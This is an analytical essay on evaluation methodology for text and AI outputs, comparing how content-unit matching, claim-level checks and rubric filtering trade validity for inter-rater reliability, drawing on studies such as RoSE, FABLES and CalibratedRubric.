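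In 1994 the education researcher Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, answered yes if reliability means only correlations between raters, but no if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion. So low agreement between raters isn't enough to dismiss a broad judgment, but an evaluator who relies on such a judgment needs some other reason to trust it.

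Some narrowing may be worth accepting in return for higher reliability. If a score's errors are random, its correlation with the intended quality is

r = c × √reliability

where c is the correlation it would have without those errors. Suppose a broad rating covers everything that matters (c = 1) but has a reliability of only 0.3. Its correlation with the intended quality is 0.55. A checklist with a reliability of 0.75 does better if its c is above 0.63. But if the evaluator averages five raters, the reliabilities rise to 0.68 and 0.94, and the checklist now needs a c above 0.85. Hiring more raters reduces random error but can't put back what the checklist leaves out.

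### Matching content units and rating whole summaries

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest measurements of what a structured protocol might leave out. Like Pyramid, its benchmark, RoSE, assesses salience using atomic content units from human-written reference summaries. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test marked which units each machine-written summary contained.

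Workers from the same pool also rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. They gave each summary three overall ratings from 1 to 5, for how well it covered the source's important content, how similar it was to the reference, and how good it seemed to workers who hadn't seen the source. Three people made each judgment. The correlations in the table compare the 12 systems' average scores.

| What workers judged | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with unit matching | Correlation with length |
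|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each unit is present | 0.75 | – | −0.30 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.55 |
| Coverage of the source | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Quality, without seeing the source | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Unit matching had by far the highest agreement, but its scores were unrelated to people's ratings of salience, or how well the summaries covered the source. The references may partly explain this, because a summary gets no credit for important content that the reference lacks. In a further comparison with four models, workers rated the references' coverage of the source at 2.94, lower than that of every model.

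Unit matching and the similarity ratings both compare a summary with the reference, and their system scores correlated at 0.76, but alpha was 0.75 for unit matching and 0.27 for the similarity ratings. Splitting the reference into units therefore seems to have raised agreement a lot without much changing what the scores measured. Most of the narrowing of the evaluation came from treating one person's summary as the standard.

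The −0.09 also depends on a correction for length. Longer summaries contain more of the reference's units, so Liu and colleagues reduced the scores of summaries longer than the reference, setting the penalty so that scores would no longer correlate with length. This moved the system with the shortest summaries from last place to fifth. The penalty is defensible because a good summary should contain all the important content and nothing else. But the coverage ratings rose strongly with length, so a score adjusted to be unrelated to length was unlikely to match them.

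Before the penalty, the published system averages correlate with length at about 0.76. If length were the only thing linking unit scores and coverage ratings, they would correlate at about 0.76 × 0.88, or 0.67. This figure is approximate because the unit averages cover 500 articles, not 100. The −0.09 is also imprecise, since with only 12 systems its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.63 to 0.51.

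### Wider quality or taste

Liu and colleagues interpret the mismatch differently. The coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who had never seen the source, and at 0.88 with summary length. Workers asked about coverage may just have been reporting which summaries they liked. If so, unit matching left out their preferences rather than some broader quality of the summaries.

A small check on four workers supports this. Their coverage ratings correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings made without the source, but at 0.19 with other workers' coverage ratings. A worker's general liking for a summary predicted their coverage rating better than the judgments of other people who had read the same article did.

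The correlation with length is weaker evidence, because longer summaries do cover more. Length also can't explain all the differences in coverage ratings. GPT-3's and BART's summaries both averaged 69.5 words, but workers rated GPT-3's coverage higher (3.76 against 3.52), even though its summaries included fewer of the reference's units. A reader without the source may still be able to tell that a summary is informative, so the two ratings should correlate somewhat even when workers are careful.

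Despite their low alpha, the coverage ratings were better than unit matching at detecting differences between systems. Averaging over many summaries removes most of the random disagreement. But if the workers shared a preference for long summaries, that preference would also produce stable differences between systems, and those differences wouldn't show which system chose its content best.

RoSE therefore shows that the two protocols measure different things, and gives good reason to doubt both. Finding out which measures salience better would require a third measure, such as whether people who read only the summary can answer questions about the article's main points.

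### What a list of true claims can hide

If every claim in a summary is understandable on its own, shuffling the sentences doesn't change the claim list or its score, though it may make the summary unreadable.

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a claim score can leave out. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels to judge 3,158 claims from AI summaries of 26 books. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and the researchers sorted these comments by type of complaint.

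| Model | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% | 62% |

Readers said that even the most faithful model left out something important in about half of its summaries. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4. Each model had at most 26 summaries, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Readers also said that at least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book, which checking claims one at a time would not reveal.

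The comments don't show whether readers would agree about the omissions. A summary of a few hundred words has to leave out nearly all of a novel, and two readers could easily disagree about which subplot it should have kept. Raters who work from a claim list aren't asked about omissions, so their ratings don't reflect this disagreement.

True claims can also mislead when an answer combines them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies for names that several people share. In one biography, Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football coach. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography gets a perfect FActScore even though it merges two people into one.

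Chiang and Lee changed the protocol to catch this. Human annotators first decided how many people a reader would think the text was about, then checked all the claims about each apparent person against a single Wikipedia page. For 100 biographies by Llama-13b-chat, the share of supported claims fell from 94.8% to 78.4%. For Tulu, another open model, it fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put Tulu ahead. A claim score can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order even when every verdict behind it is correct. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, and both models are old, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is now.

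The revised protocol still can't catch a false connection between true claims, such as Chiang and Lee's example that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The method by Magomere and colleagues could help because it keeps causal relations when it splits a text. Splitting the reference instead of the answer helps with omissions, but each of these fixes addresses a fault that someone had already identified.

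### Deleting the criteria that judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, tested an automatic way to remove criteria on which LLM judges disagree. At least three judges apply each criterion to a set of outputs, and the criterion then gets a score of

(1 + number of outputs with a unanimous verdict) / (2 + number of outputs)

The strictest version of the filter drops every criterion that scores below 0.80. With 15 outputs, a criterion is kept if the judges are unanimous on at least 13 of them.

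The filter kept fewer than half the criteria for two groups of financial research tasks, 286 of 624 in the first and 81 of 195 in the second. Kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 in the first group and from 0.88 to 0.97 in the second. These gains are weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference verdicts also came from models and removing disputed criteria almost inevitably raises agreement.

The researchers also compared the judges with attorneys' verdicts from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.743 after filtering. This is better evidence because the filter never used the attorneys' verdicts, and it suggests that models are somewhat more likely to match people where they also match each other. But the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.13 between a criterion's score and the judges' agreement with the attorneys on it. The judges matched the attorneys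 more often because the filter removed some of the harder criteria, not because they got better at applying any criterion.

A filter like this could sharply change what a rubric measures. Suppose half of a rubric's criteria are about listing facts and half are about critical analysis, and three judges are unanimous on 86% of outputs for the first kind and 72% for the second. With 15 outputs, about 65% of the listing criteria would survive but only 16% of the analysis criteria, so critical analysis would fall from half of the rubric to a fifth. The rates are invented, but the gap between them is similar to the one Rao and Callison-Burch found. Their LLM judges disagreed even more (36.7%) on criteria with numerical thresholds, although there were only 30 such judgments. Whether an output meets a threshold hardly seems like a matter of taste, so clearer wording might resolve many of those disagreements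 without deleting any criteria.

The deleted criteria may still be useful. For the lowest-scoring quarter of criteria, mean kappa with the reference verdicts was 0.50 in one financial group and 0.56 in the other. The verdicts on these criteria were noisy but far from random, and adding more judges might have made them usable.

The filter also can't detect mistakes that all the judges share, so a criterion that every judge applies too generously will pass easily. On the legal answers, the LLM judges said yes 56–63% of the time and the attorneys 47%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and the lower coverage, and note that their method can't recover aspects of quality missing from the original criteria.

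Some protocols delete criteria for reasons other than disagreement. Chen and colleagues' method also gives no weight to criteria that every system passes or every system fails, because they don't help to rank the systems. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, removes these criteria too, and any that the two best-scoring systems fail but the worst passes. Yet a criterion that every system fails may reveal a shared weakness, and one that only the best-scoring systems fail may be the only evidence of a fault in them.

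These losses may not matter much for ranking systems. On one group of financial tasks, Chen and colleagues needed 49 well-chosen criteria to reproduce the systems' order closely, or 131 if the criteria were chosen at random. But a bank deciding whether to rely on a report would want to know about a fault even if it didn't change the ranking.

### One standard or many views

Whether narrowing is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard set out in the guidelines, and disagreement means someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and their disagreements are part of the result.

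Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This randomised trial with people found a very large effect, and trials of this kind are missing for long AI answers. Telling people to apply a definition made no difference by itself; they needed the detailed guidelines. The figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of verdicts with the guidelines and about 20% without them, so the gain doesn't come from one label becoming dominant.

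The people in the first group may have disagreed because they hold different views about hate speech, and there is no reason to think the guidelines changed those views. A company enforcing a content policy can ignore these differences, but a researcher who wants to know how many people find a post hateful would learn very little from the third group.

The same choice arises with summaries. A hospital may require every discharge summary to list current medicines, and a checklist is broad enough to enforce that policy. If the hospital wants to know whether doctors find the summaries useful, a score based on the same checklist would leave out most of the information it needs. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the aim unstated, because the resulting labels neither reflect one standard consistently nor represent people's views properly.

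Collecting a representative range of opinions on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the relevant population, according to Röttger and colleagues. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake when there is no correct answer to compare with. Two or three raters giving personal impressions won't capture the range of views that a survey would, or be as consistent as raters who follow a shared policy.

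### Safeguards

An evaluator can add a broader judgment to a structured protocol, most simply an overall rating or a choice between two answers. If experts prefer answers that score badly on the rubric, the rubric may be missing something.

The problem is again that the broader judgment may reflect taste. In Yang and colleagues' study, where attorneys did better by choosing between answers than by scoring them, the rubrics seem to have missed much of the difference in quality, because better and worse answers got the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. But the better answers also tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the attorneys' preference for the better answers.

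The attorneys had originally chosen the better answer 66.9% of the time, or 16.9 points above chance. Removing 66% of that margin leaves about 56%, compared with 54.2% for the rubric. This adjustment removes too much if good legal answers need the extra length, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Still, evaluators should check how length affects overall judgments before treating them as a measure of what the rubric missed.

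A free-text field lets raters say what is wrong. Most of what *FABLES* reveals about omissions, chronology and emphasis came from readers' comments, which were specific enough for the researchers to sort. But the instructions had asked readers to look for omissions and misplaced emphasis, so an empty box marked "other comments" might produce much less. Comments are better for finding new criteria than for scoring, because a reader who doesn't mention an omission hasn't confirmed that nothing is missing.

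Evaluators can also test whether rubric scores predict which of two answers experts prefer. Lv and colleagues used this test to train a model that writes rubrics. The model received a reward of +1 when its rubric gave the higher score to the report that experts preferred, and −1 otherwise. On comparisons held back from training, the resulting rubrics predicted experts' preferences better than generic rubrics or rubrics written by a model that was only prompted.

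A rubric can pass this test and still lack a criterion it needs, because the test detects the omission only if the two reports differ on that criterion. Lv and colleagues filtered out reports with evident factual errors, so a rubric with no criterion for factual accuracy could do well on their pairs and then fail badly on reports that contain errors.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, ran a similar test on three benchmarks. Qwen3-30B, judging with short human-written criteria, picked the preferred response 52%, 76% and 62% of the time. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, did so 64%, 90% and 79% of the time without a rubric. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between the models rather than the effect of the rubrics. In RubricBench, where the same models judged with and without rubrics, human-written rubrics brought their judgments much closer to people's preferences.

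Dhole and colleagues also had models turn the criteria into computer programs, which always give the same response the same score. This consistency did not ensure that the scores were good. Two programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the preferred response 91% of the time for arguments but only 40% of the time for medical answers, where guessing would give 50%.

None of these studies tested whether adding a safeguard to a panel's protocol leads to better conclusions. A fairly easy test would be to collect pairs of answers of similar length that get the same rubric score, and ask several experts independently which is better. If the experts agree no more often than chance, the rubric may already cover most of what they can judge consistently. If they agree much more often, they share a standard that the rubric leaves out, and their reasons should suggest what to add.
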